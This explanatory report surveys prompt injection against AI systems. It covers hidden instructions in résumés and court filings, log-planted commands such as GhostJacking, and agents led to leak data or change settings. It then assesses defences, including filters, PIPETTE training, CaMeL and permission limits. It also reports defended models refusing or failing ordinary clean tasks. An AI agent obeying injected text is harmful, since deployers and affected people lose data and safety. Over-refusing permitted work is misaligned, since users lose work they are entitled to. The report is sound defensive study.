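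Hidden instructions, such as demands for a top score, were much rarer. The paper's percentages imply about 140 résumés, or one in 1,400. These instructions made up 4.3% of the hidden text in the older of the study's two datasets and 9.5% in the newer one, so applicants may be using them more. None of the hidden text resembled the apparently nonsensical strings that researchers generate by computer to mislead a particular model.

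The paper's detailed results don't really support its abstract's claim that hidden injections have become noticeably more common over the past one to two years. In the dataset that goes back to 2019, the share of résumés with hidden text was 0.6% to 0.8% until the end of 2023 and rose to about 1.2% in 2024. By the second half of 2025 it had fallen to 0.67%, back within its earlier range. The share also fell in the newer dataset, although the estimated number of such résumés grew because hireEZ was handling more applications.

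These are all attempts, and the study had no information about who got an interview or a job. The researchers did not test attacks on live hiring systems because that might have harmed applicants. Companies that extract skills and experience into separate fields before ranking applicants may discard a hidden instruction without noticing it. A hidden skill could survive the extraction, which might explain why applicants prefer to hide skills rather than instructions.

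*ResumeShield* (2026), a later paper on the same problem, cites controlled experiments in which hidden self-promotion improved an applicant's ranking when the candidates were of similar quality and few of them used it. The advantage collapsed when many did. A lone cheat could therefore take an interview from a slightly better applicant. If cheating became common, most of the harm would fall on the employer, whose ranking would no longer be much use for telling applicants apart.

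The employer might also struggle to detect the manipulation using a general security product. In a test on 10,000 of the hireEZ résumés, two such products found only 5% and 7% of the manipulated ones. A third found 87%, but fewer than 1% of the résumés it flagged had been manipulated.

### Court filings

Attempted attacks on courts are better documented, because judges publish their reasons when they punish someone. A labour court in Parauapebas, Brazil, fined two lawyers for hiding a command in white text in an employment claim. Galileu, an AI tool that Brazilian courts use to review filings, flagged the command, according to JetStream Security's *AI Advisory*.

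*Institutional AI and Sanctions* (2026), an article by the Brazilian law firm Elias, Matias Advogados, reports that the hidden text told any AI tool to prepare a superficial defence and leave the supporting documents unchallenged. The employer's lawyers write the defence, so the text makes more sense as an attack on them. They might have used an AI tool to draft their reply and filed a weak one. JetStream, a security company, instead presents the text as an attempt to manipulate the court's AI. The court set the joint penalty at 10% of the value of the claim.

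The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, records further cases in its database of AI incidents. OECD's *Lawyer Sanctioned for Prompt Injection Attempt to Manipulate Court AI System* (2026) concerns a lawyer in Salvador, Bahia, whose hidden prompt Galileu also detected. OECD's *Lawyers Use Prompt Injection to Manipulate Judicial AI Systems in Brazil* (2026) describes several more filings, notably at the state court of Minas Gerais, that led to sanctions and to ethical and criminal investigations, and classes them as realised harm. However, AI wrote both summaries, and the second mentions only fines, investigations and doubts about the courts' integrity as harm, without identifying any judgment that the prompts changed.

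A plaintiff in Connecticut hid text asking any AI model that read his filing to agree with it. The law firm Alston & Bird quotes the text from a court decision of 6 August 2026 and explains that he wanted the court to grant a motion it had already denied. Someone at the court noticed the hidden text. According to 404 Media's *Person Hides Prompt Injection in Legal Filing*, the judge pointed out that the court doesn't use AI to process documents, so the attempt could not have worked there. The plaintiff's later filings contained more hidden text, including a link to a cartoon clip.

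We know about these attempts because somebody caught them. A hidden instruction that worked would probably have produced an ordinary-looking summary or a rather poor brief of the kind courts already see. We therefore can't tell from the published sanctions how many attempts succeeded.

### Medical records and advice

In medicine, a successful attack can injure someone. Suppose a hospital uses a model to summarise referral letters, test results and messages before each appointment. A patient who wants a controlled painkiller could hide text in a letter telling the model to leave a past addiction out of the summary. The doctor would then prescribe from a false history. Reading the original letter could reveal the omission, but the hospital probably bought the system to save doctors that reading time.

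A summary that omitted a patient's allergy would be more serious. Few people have a reason to cause that on purpose, but it could happen by accident if an attacker's text, written to get a bill approved or a referral moved up the queue, made the model drop other parts of the record.

When a chatbot advises the public directly, the harm from an attack depends on whose text the model reads. A user who talks it into giving dangerous advice mostly endangers themselves. If the chatbot also searches the web, the seller of a useless remedy might influence the advice that thousands of strangers receive, and some of them might stop taking a treatment that works. Both examples are hypothetical. The main difference from the hiring cases is that a patient may not recover from taking the wrong drug, while an employer can correct a bad hire later.

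### Lost monitoring and service

Companies also use AI to look for attacks. If an attacker misleads that AI, a security team might mark a dangerous file as safe and let it spread. Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes malware that contained a message for any AI model analysing it. The message failed to mislead the models that Check Point tried. The malware looked like an experiment or an unfinished part of something larger, and its author's motive is unknown.

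Attackers can also plant instructions in a system's logs, which record what people send to it, including requests it rejects. In August 2026, the startup Tenet demonstrated a technique called GhostJacking at DEF CON, a hacker conference. In one version, Cloudflare's firewall blocks a malicious request and records it word for word. When an analyst later asks an AI agent to review the event, the agent follows the instructions in the log. SecurityWeek reports that the agent changed the company's domain settings to point to an attacker's address, which could send visitors to the attacker's website instead of the company's.

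Tenet also reported that a compromised agent stole cloud credentials through Datadog, a monitoring service. On Sentry, which developers use to track errors, one AI system presented the attacker to the next as trustworthy. SecurityWeek notes that nearly half of Fortune 500 companies use Cloudflare, and nearly half use Datadog. Far fewer are at risk, because the attack needs an agent that both reads the logs and has permission to change something important. According to PointGuard AI's *GhostJacking Turns Trusted Security Alerts Into Agent Commands*, all the reported attacks were laboratory tests.

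Check Point has also described a log-reading agent that received an instruction to stop recording. This is a security vendor's account, so it should not count as a confirmed loss without other evidence. A gap in the log does harm indirectly, by giving an intruder time to do something else and depriving investigators of the record they would need to work out what happened.

An attacker can also run up a deployer's computing costs. Many agents send the whole context back to the model at each step, so every step costs more than the one before. If each step adds *k* tokens to the context, the total after *n* steps is:

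*k* + 2*k* + … + *nk* = *kn*(*n* + 1) / 2

If each step adds 1,000 tokens and the model processes all the accumulated text again, ten steps use 55,000 tokens and 100 steps use 5.05 million. An attacker who makes the task ten times longer therefore makes it about 92 times more expensive. Some developers charge less for repeated text, and a limit on the number of steps caps the bill. But if the deployer reaches its spending limit, the system may stop working for everybody, and an attack that used a few hundred euros' worth of tokens could leave a shop without customer service for a weekend.

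The résumé study shows that long documents can strain a system even without an attack. The study's second, more precise detector compares pictures of each page with the text that software extracts from the file. It takes about 25 seconds and costs 1.3 cents per résumé, compared with 1.35 seconds and about a hundredth of a cent for the main detector. About a quarter of the 83,277 résumés in one dataset did not get a valid result from both detectors, mostly because the second ran out of time on unusually long files. An attacker could exploit the same weakness to slow down such a system or avoid its checks.

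### Factories, grids and other physical processes

Operational technology is the computers and controllers that run physical processes in plants, grids and transport. In December 2025, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre and seven partner agencies published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. It lists prompt injection among the risks of connecting AI to these systems. It also lists possible effects of such cybersecurity risks, including system downtime, financial losses and danger to people.

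The guidance uses a common model that divides an industrial company's systems into levels. Sensors and motors are at level 0, local controllers at level 1, and the screens and software that operators use to supervise a process at level 2. Level 3 contains systems that cover the whole site, and levels 4 and 5 are the business network. Companies typically use language models at the top two levels, sometimes on data exported from the plant. The AI at lower levels is mostly predictive software, such as programs that look for signs of wear in sensor readings. An attacker's text therefore usually has to pass from the language model through several levels before it can affect physical equipment such as a valve.

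An attack could reach the equipment through a person. Suppose the pump manufacturer tests new pumps at high pressure, and an AI adviser reads maintenance notes and sensor summaries to recommend settings. An outside contractor's note contains a forged inspection record for a worn hose. The adviser recommends a normal test, and an operator who has followed dozens of good recommendations enters the settings. The access controls don't block the command because it is valid and comes from an authorised employee. CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that staff who rely heavily on AI may miss safety information that the AI misses. They suggest training operators to check the AI's output against other evidence, such as a separate temperature or vibration sensor.

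If an agent can change the settings itself, the attacker doesn't need to mislead a human operator. The agent turns the hostile text into a command, and the controller carries it out. The main added danger is speed, because the process might reach an unsafe state before an operator looks at the screen. Partly for this reason, the guidance advises companies to limit active control by AI without human involvement.

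Even then, a bad command doesn't necessarily cause an accident. A mechanical relief valve opens at a certain pressure whatever command the controller has sent to the pump. The guidance also calls for failsafes that return a process to conventional automation or manual control. With these in place, an attack would probably stop the production line, which can still be very expensive. An attacker who only wants to stop production might make the adviser raise false alarms until someone shuts the line down.

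One example in the guidance shows how a company might overlook an attack. An imaginary organisation wants AI to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and the risk the example identifies is that staff might replace equipment too early. That is a reasonable worry about an inaccurate model, but an attacker would be more likely to want the model to report that a generator is healthy when it is about to fail.

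Stolen information could also help attackers cause physical damage. CISA and ASD's ACSC point out that network diagrams, equipment lists and safety documents stay useful to attackers for a long time. An assistant on the business network could leak the drawings an intruder needs to sabotage a machine, even if the assistant isn't connected to any machine.

The agencies judge that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" because they are unreliable and can invent plausible but false answers. The advice would therefore apply even without an attack.

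None of the attacks described above caused confirmed physical harm, and the guidance does not report an adversarial prompt attack that injured anyone or damaged equipment. The lack of a published case is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a company might keep such an accident quiet. It might also blame the operator who entered the settings, particularly if it had kept no copy of what the adviser had read.

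## What defences achieve and what risk they leave

Companies defend generative AI against adversarial prompts in four main ways. They filter what enters and leaves the model, use models that developers have trained to give less weight to text from outsiders, build systems in which that text can't determine which actions the system takes, and limit what the system can do without a person's approval. All four make the system somewhat less useful. An agent could resist every attack by refusing every request, so a fair test has to count both the attacks an agent resists and the ordinary tasks it still completes.

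*PIPETTE* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison on AgentDojo, a public benchmark that gives an agent 97 ordinary tasks in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel systems. The table shows the results for Qwen3-4B, a small model from Alibaba, averaged over five types of attack that other researchers wrote in advance. The PIPETTE defence is the team's own.

| Defence | Kind | Attack success rate | Tasks completed under attack | Tasks completed without an attack |
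|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 33.3% | 44.5% | 61.9% |
| Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after outside text | 17.1% | 49.1% | 60.8% |
| PromptGuard | Filter | 10.3% | 25.5% | 63.9% |
| PIGuard | Filter | 3.3% | 33.8% | 63.9% |
| MELON | Runs the agent twice and compares | 3.9% | 37.7% | 54.6% |
| CaMeL | Separates outside text from planning | 1.7% | 37.1% | 57.7% |
| PIPETTE | Training | 0.5% | 57.9% | 65.0% |

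### Filtering inputs and outputs

An input filter is usually a small model that reads each email, web page or tool result before the main model does and blocks anything that looks like an injection. An output filter checks the main model's reply or proposed action. A deployer can add either filter to a rented model without changing the model, which probably explains much of their appeal.

Attacks on PromptGuard succeeded 10.3% of the time on average, but the rate varied widely by attack type. The filter stopped every attack of two types and nearly every attack of a third, but the other two types succeeded 20% and 31% of the time. A deployer who had tested only the first three types would have thought the filter stopped almost every attack.

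When the filters in this test flag an email or document, they discard all of it, including the parts the agent needs. With PromptGuard, the agent completed 25.5% of its tasks under attack, far fewer than with no defence. A vandal who can comment on a bug report could easily keep the agent from reading any of the report by including a suspicious phrase in the comment.

False alarms can also make a model complete fewer tasks when nobody is attacking. In tests without attacks, PromptGuard did no harm to Qwen3-4B, but it lowered the share of tasks that Meta's Llama-3.1-8B completed from 40.2% to 32.0%.

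MELON runs the agent a second time with the user's request masked, to check whether the outside text alone produces the same actions. It blocked most attacks, but tasks took 2 to 3.5 times as long.

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser et al., 2025) points out that a filter means an attacker must deceive two models instead of one. This makes an attack harder but does not guarantee protection, because the second model can also make mistakes.

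### Training models to rank instructions

Developers also train models to rank instructions by source, so that the system prompt outranks the user and the user outranks a retrieved document. A common method is to plant an injection in the material for an ordinary task and reward the model only if it finishes the task without obeying the injection. The model can refuse a harmful request from a user, but if it refuses to read a supplier's email because of one injected line, the planner doesn't get the delivery date.

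OpenAI built this kind of ranking into its open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B, but in tests by He and colleagues, five types of pre-written attack still succeeded against it 47.3% of the time on average. Attacks succeeded in fewer than 1% of attempts against Meta-SecAlign, a version of Llama-3.1-8B trained specifically to resist injections. However, Meta-SecAlign completed only 29.9% of tasks that contained no attack, compared with 40.2% for the original model. Such training can teach models to stop whenever anything in the data looks suspicious.

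Ranking by source also fails if the surrounding software misidentifies the source, as OpenClaw did in the LivePI test with strangers in a group chat.

*SecPO* (2026), which describes another training method, separates three goals. A model should ignore injected content while doing its task. It should be able to process text that looks like an instruction, such as a recipe, without obeying it. And it should follow an outsider's instruction only when the user's request allows it. The method's training data targets the first goal. The third is harder because an instruction can be relevant to a task even if the user hasn't authorised it. The attacks that still succeeded against the best SecPO model resembled social engineering, and were often disguised as a necessary step in the user's task.

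### When more training attacks gave a weaker defence

Developers usually generate at least some of the training attacks with an automated tool. They run the tool against the model, collect the attacks that work, and train the model to resist them. A November 2026 study by He and colleagues used two published tools, RL-Hammer and PISmith, to test whether developers should prefer the tool whose attacks succeed most often.

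Each tool attacked Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B on 560 training cases, each pairing a user's task with an attacker's goal. The team then retrained both models on each tool's collection of attacks in two ways: supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to copy recorded correct actions, and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts the task itself and receives a score. The team tested the retrained models on 40 different cases, using three attacks not used in training. The table gives the number of cases in which whichever of the three attacks did best succeeded, with the number of attacks in each training collection in brackets.

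| Model and training method | RL-Hammer's attacks | PISmith's attacks | PIPETTE's attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 11 (4,282) | 19 (7,132) | 8 (8,299) |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 (4,282) | 5 (7,132) | 1 (8,299) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reinforcement learning | 10 (1,671) | 11 (1,783) | 4 (2,112) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, supervised fine-tuning | 6 (1,671) | 8 (1,783) | 2 (2,112) |

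PISmith supplied the larger collection for both models, yet its attacks produced the weaker defence in three of the four setups. Only the gap in the top row is wide. The two Llama gaps are one case and two cases, and PISmith's Llama collection was only 7% larger than RL-Hammer's. A bigger collection therefore doesn't reliably help, but the data are too limited to show that it does harm.

The PIPETTE column suggests that size itself is not the problem. The team's own attack tool gathered the largest collection of attacks for both models and produced the strongest defence in every setup, probably because its attacks were more varied. A tool rewarded for each successful attack tends to find one trick, such as claiming that the user's task is already finished, and reuse it everywhere. RL-Hammer and PISmith both have features meant to encourage variety, but these respond to differences in wording.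 RL-Hammer's developers found that changing capital letters or adding irrelevant text was enough to satisfy them.

PIPETTE instead uses a language model to describe how each successful attack works, leaving out details such as names and account numbers. Software reduces these descriptions to 32 recurring techniques, and the attack tool earns extra reward for a success that the known techniques don't explain. Another language model judges how well the known techniques explain each success, but the researchers haven't checked its judgements against human ones. They also don't claim that lack of variety is the only cause of the weaker defences.

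Zorz (2026) argues in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* that when a vendor says it has tested an agent against thousands of successful attacks, the customer should ask how many of those attacks were distinct.

The full PIPETTE method also trains the model to check, before each action, whether the latest tool result contains an attempt to redirect it and whether the action serves the user's request. Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.1-8B both completed slightly more clean tasks after this training.

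### Persistent attackers

Defences tested only on fixed attacks tend to look stronger than they are. He and colleagues therefore also used two search programs that rewrite an injection after each failure, one for up to 250 attempts per case and the other for up to 248. The second program, a genetic search that keeps and alters its most promising attempts, was the more successful:

| Model | No added defence | Earlier training defence | PIPETTE |
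|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7 of 40 | 5 of 40 (Meta-SecAlign) | 1 of 40 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 28 of 40 | 12 of 40 (SecOPD) | 2 of 40 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 37 of 40 | | 4 of 40 |

SecOPD had stopped more than 99% of the pre-written attacks on AgentDojo but failed in 12 of these 40 cases. Part of the drop comes from the team's choice of cases in which simple attacks had already beaten an undefended Qwen3-4B, so the rates are stress-test results, not estimates for ordinary work.

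PIPETTE's results are good, but the model that wrote the injections had only about 4 billion parameters and no information about how PIPETTE works. An attacker who had read the paper and used a stronger model might do considerably better. Even four successful attacks in 40 would be too many for an agent that can make payments.

### Keeping outside text from choosing actions

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, from organisations including IBM, Google and ETH Zurich, doubt that a general-purpose agent built on current language models can offer reliable safety guarantees. They propose more limited agents, built on the principle that untrusted text an agent has read must not be able to trigger a harmful action. They describe six designs that follow this principle to different degrees.

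The strictest is the action selector, in which the model picks an action from a fixed list in response to a request and never receives the result. Such a customer service bot could send a customer a link to their last order but couldn't answer a question about what the order contained.

In plan-then-execute, the model commits to a list of tool calls before it reads any outside data. If a user asks it to send today's schedule to the boss, it commits to reading the calendar and emailing the boss. A hostile calendar entry can't add a recipient, but it can change the email's contents.

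The map-reduce design gives each document to a separate model, which can return only a simple result, such as whether the document is an invoice. A hostile file can cause its model to label it an invoice, but it can't affect how the other files are read. The design also prevents any model from comparing the documents' full text.

Context minimisation defends against attacks by the user. Suppose a customer asks for a quote on a car and adds an argument for a huge discount. The system turns the request into a database search, then deletes the customer's message before the model writes its answer. This removes the argument, along with anything else the customer wanted the answer to address.

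The other two designs are the dual LLM, which Willison proposed in 2023, and code-then-execute. In a dual LLM, one model plans and uses tools but never sees outside text, while another reads that text but has no tools. In code-then-execute, the planning model writes its plan as a computer program. CaMeL combines the two.

### CaMeL step by step

Google DeepMind published CaMeL in 2025. Suppose the pump manufacturer's planner asks a CaMeL assistant to find the new delivery time in the seal supplier's latest email and send it to the assembly plant, whose address the planner provides.

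1. The privileged model receives the planner's request and descriptions of the available tools, but none of the company's emails. It writes a short program in a restricted version of the Python programming language. The program fetches the supplier's email, extracts the delivery time and sends it to the plant.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. It fetches the email and stores it without showing it to the privileged model.
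3. The interpreter gives the email to the quarantined model, which has no tools. This model returns a delivery time in the format that the program specifies.
4. The interpreter tags every value with its source and with who may read it. CaMeL calls these tags capabilities, a looser use of Hardy's term. The delivery time inherits the email's tags because it came from the email.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks the tags against the company's policies. The plant's address came from the planner, so the interpreter sends the message.

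If the supplier's email also contains an instruction to forward a contract to a stranger, only the quarantined model reads the instruction, and the program has no step for forwarding contracts. The supplier can still give a wrong delivery time.

The tags matter more if the planner asks the assistant to reply to an address mentioned in the email. A hostile email could then make the quarantined model return the attacker's address, and the privileged model would use it without seeing it. Willison's original dual-LLM design had this flaw, as he acknowledges in *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (2025). CaMeL's tags mark the address as coming from an untrusted source, so its interpreter can refuse to send the message or ask the planner first.

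The planner can't ask a CaMeL assistant to "do whatever the supplier's email says", because the privileged model has to plan the work without reading the email. *The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) surveys many defences and finds that most can't support tasks like this, where the next step depends on what the agent has just read. Another common example is following the setup instructions in a software project.

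### CaMeL's results and later work

CaMeL's developers claimed in 2025 that it "effectively solves the AgentDojo benchmark", in a passage that Willison quotes. He called CaMeL the first mitigation he had seen that claimed to provide strong guarantees. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) says that in the original results, CaMeL eliminated nearly all attacks with comparable task performance.

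Later tests mostly support the security claim but differ on usefulness. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports that none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but that CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 clean tasks, compared with 59 for SecureClaw's own defence. In the tests by He and colleagues, Qwen3-4B completed 57.7% of clean tasks with CaMeL and 61.9% without it, a much smaller difference. Both teams were promoting defences of their own. The gap between their results suggests that the loss of usefulness depends heavily on the model and on how researchers connect CaMeL to the benchmark.

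Newer models seem to lose less performance under CaMeL's restrictions. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) tested CaMeL with five models on 112 multi-step professional tasks. On average, it lowered task success by 21.6 percentage points, but by only 13.4 for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. Even the smaller drop is substantial for a company that bought an agent to save work.

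The same researchers found a gap in CaMeL's protection when several agents work together. Their demonstration involved three agents, all using CaMeL. A user asked a coordinating agent to send a colleague a summary of some job applications. The applicant database contained a hostile instruction, which the database agent and the coordinator both treated as data. The coordinator then put the summary, including the hostile instruction, into its request to the third agent, which sends messages. That agent treated the whole request as coming from its user, so it also emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

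Peters-Gill and colleagues call this "boundary laundering". Their fix gives agents separate channels for instructions and data, with an interpreter that keeps anything derived from a tool result out of the instruction channel. Across 949 attacks per model on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and zero with the fix. The attacks were static, and GPT-5.5 resisted all of them with no defence. The researchers switched off CaMeL's data policies, so the results don't measure how well those policies work.

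These policies are also a burden to write. Each applies to one tool call at a time, so it can't easily express a rule such as "resolve or escalate every incident ticket before finishing". *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by checking the whole program before it runs. This check can also reject a plan that lacks a necessary approval, a problem CaMeL might detect only at the last step, after running all the earlier ones. A company may also loosen its policies to get work done. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) notes that systems of this type often relax their guarantees to stay usable, and argues that reviewers should examine exactly those exceptions.

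CaMeL also uses more computing. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026), agents operated a computer on 17 tasks, with up to five attempts at each. CaMeL made the models generate about 35 times as many tokens, and the tasks cost $5.40 in total, or about 32 cents each. Additional checks for misleading content on the screen raised the total to between $11.57 and $18.37. These sums might be negligible for an office that runs occasional tasks, but even at 32 cents each, a million tasks a month would cost a company about $320,000.

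### Limits on permissions and human approval

Permission limits work even if the model fails to detect an attack. Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP recommends giving an agent fewer tools, fewer functions within each tool and narrower permissions. Suppose a shop lets an agent issue refunds of up to €50 each and €500 a day, and the payment system enforces both limits. The shop can lose at most €500 a day through false refunds, but a customer with a genuine claim for €80 has to wait for a member of staff.

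Limits like these are the easiest defence to reason about because deployers can calculate the worst case in advance. They work less well when the harm is hard to quantify. For example, there is no obvious daily limit on how many confidential contracts an agent should read, and one might be enough to lose a customer.

A company can require a person's approval for actions that it can't forbid but doesn't want an agent to take alone. This makes most sense for payments, deletions and messages to outsiders. People are often better than models at judging whether an action matches what somebody wanted, but too many requests make them careless, as when a buyer approves routine reminders all morning. An agent that asks for 200 approvals a day, at 20 seconds each, also takes up more than an hour of somebody's time.

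The content of the approval request matters as much as the number of requests. If the agent writes the request, a hostile email could also influence the description the reviewer reads. Ordinary software should instead show the actual recipient, amount and attachments. A system like CaMeL can also show where each value came from, and can ask for approval only in cases such as an unfamiliar address taken from an outsider's email. Fewer, more specific requests give the reviewer a better chance of noticing something wrong.

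### Whether the problem can be solved or only contained

None of the five organisations below claims to have solved prompt injection, so they disagree less than the public argument suggests. OpenAI (2025), in *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks*, compared it to web scams and considered it unlikely that anyone would ever fully solve it. Anthropic (2025), in *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, reported that attacks on its browser agent succeeded about 1% of the time and said that this was still a meaningful risk. Google DeepMind, in its CaMeL paper, said that prompt injection remains unsolved because companies have to write and maintain policies and users get tired of approval requests.

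Britain's NCSC doubts that prompt injection will ever have a fix comparable to the one for SQL injection. OWASP advises companies to assume that an attacker will eventually get past the model's instruction boundary, and to limit what the model can do and where its output can go.

OpenAI and Anthropic continue to train models against new attacks, while the NCSC and OWASP want companies to plan for those models to fail. The two approaches are compatible, but the difference matters to a company with a limited budget. If it expects the next model to solve the problem, it may put off the less exciting work of removing permissions.

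Some evidence supports optimism about defences. Newer models resist many more attacks than older ones, and PIPETTE shows that training can make even small models much harder to hijack. *SecPO* suggests that defenders might gain a lasting advantage if they could train with stronger attack models than criminals have. But criminals can use capable open-weight models too, so this advantage would depend on controls that may not hold. *SecPO* also warns that recent reports of progress may have given the impression that the problem is effectively solved.

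Much of the remaining disagreement is about what counts as solving the problem. Designs that keep outside text from choosing an agent's actions already solve it in a limited sense for agents with narrow jobs. Nobody has shown a comparable guarantee for a general assistant that has to read strangers' messages and decide what to do about them, and Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian's refund example is a good reason to doubt that anyone will soon. Companies should plan on containment for general assistants and be suspicious of any vendor that promises more.

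### Who bears the residual risk

Somebody has to bear the risk that remains after these defences, and software vendors don't always accept it. ServiceNow sells a platform that companies use to handle support requests and other internal work. In late 2025, Aaron Costello, a researcher at the security company AppOmni, found that one of the platform's AI agents could follow a hostile instruction in a support ticket and recruit other agents to help. In his test, the agents retrieved sensitive data from somebody else's ticket and emailed it out. They worked with the permissions of the user who triggered them, often an administrator.

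According to AdExchanger's *How Agentic AI Can Break In The Real World*, ServiceNow replied that the system was operating "as designed". It updated its documentation and emailed customers about the risk, but left the feature on by default. This is Costello's account, and AppOmni benefits when vendors leave risky settings to their customers because it sells a product that finds them.

ServiceNow's position has some merit. Customers buy these agents because they work together, and there may be no single faulty line of code to correct. Costello said that the only fix would be to involve a person, which would undercut the automation. But the feature is on by default, so a customer who never reads the documentation takes on the risk without knowing it. If it were off by default, customers would at least have to decide to turn it on. ServiceNow had quickly fixed another flaw AppOmni found, which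 let an attacker impersonate an account holder by knowing only their email address. It treated that flaw as its own responsibility, but considered the hijacked agents largely the customer's responsibility.

European law will give some vendors less room to do this. Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of cybersecurity and to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. It names "model evasion" but not prompt injection. The BSI defines evasion broadly enough to include prompt injection. NIST's definition is narrower, so a lawyer using it would have to rely on the article's general wording, which seems wide enough to cover a hostile document.

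The duty does not apply yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026, in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, that an amending law had moved the start of the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists as sensitive, including recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

Article 15 mainly binds the provider, the Act's term for whoever develops a system, or has one developed, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. If the pump manufacturer built a CV-screening tool on a rented model, it could be the provider and couldn't simply shift responsibility to the model's developer. If it bought a finished tool, the vendor would have the Article 15 duty. The manufacturer would still have to follow the instructions, assign people to oversee the tool and monitor how it works.

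The article also leaves much of the risk unchanged. It requires only "appropriate" security, so a provider could comply and still suffer a successful attack. Many business agents, probably including the manufacturer's purchasing agent, don't count as high-risk. For those, who pays will depend mostly on contracts and general law, and a large vendor usually has more power than its customers to set the contract terms.

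The people with the least control are often not party to the contract between vendor and deployer. A job applicant who loses an interview because of someone else's hidden text can't inspect the screening tool, and a person whose details were exposed through a support ticket can't inspect the agent that read it. The deployer can at least withdraw the agent's permissions. Before connecting an agent to anything valuable, the deployer should ask the vendor to state in writing whether a hijacked agent is a defect the vendor will fix or a setting the customer must manage.
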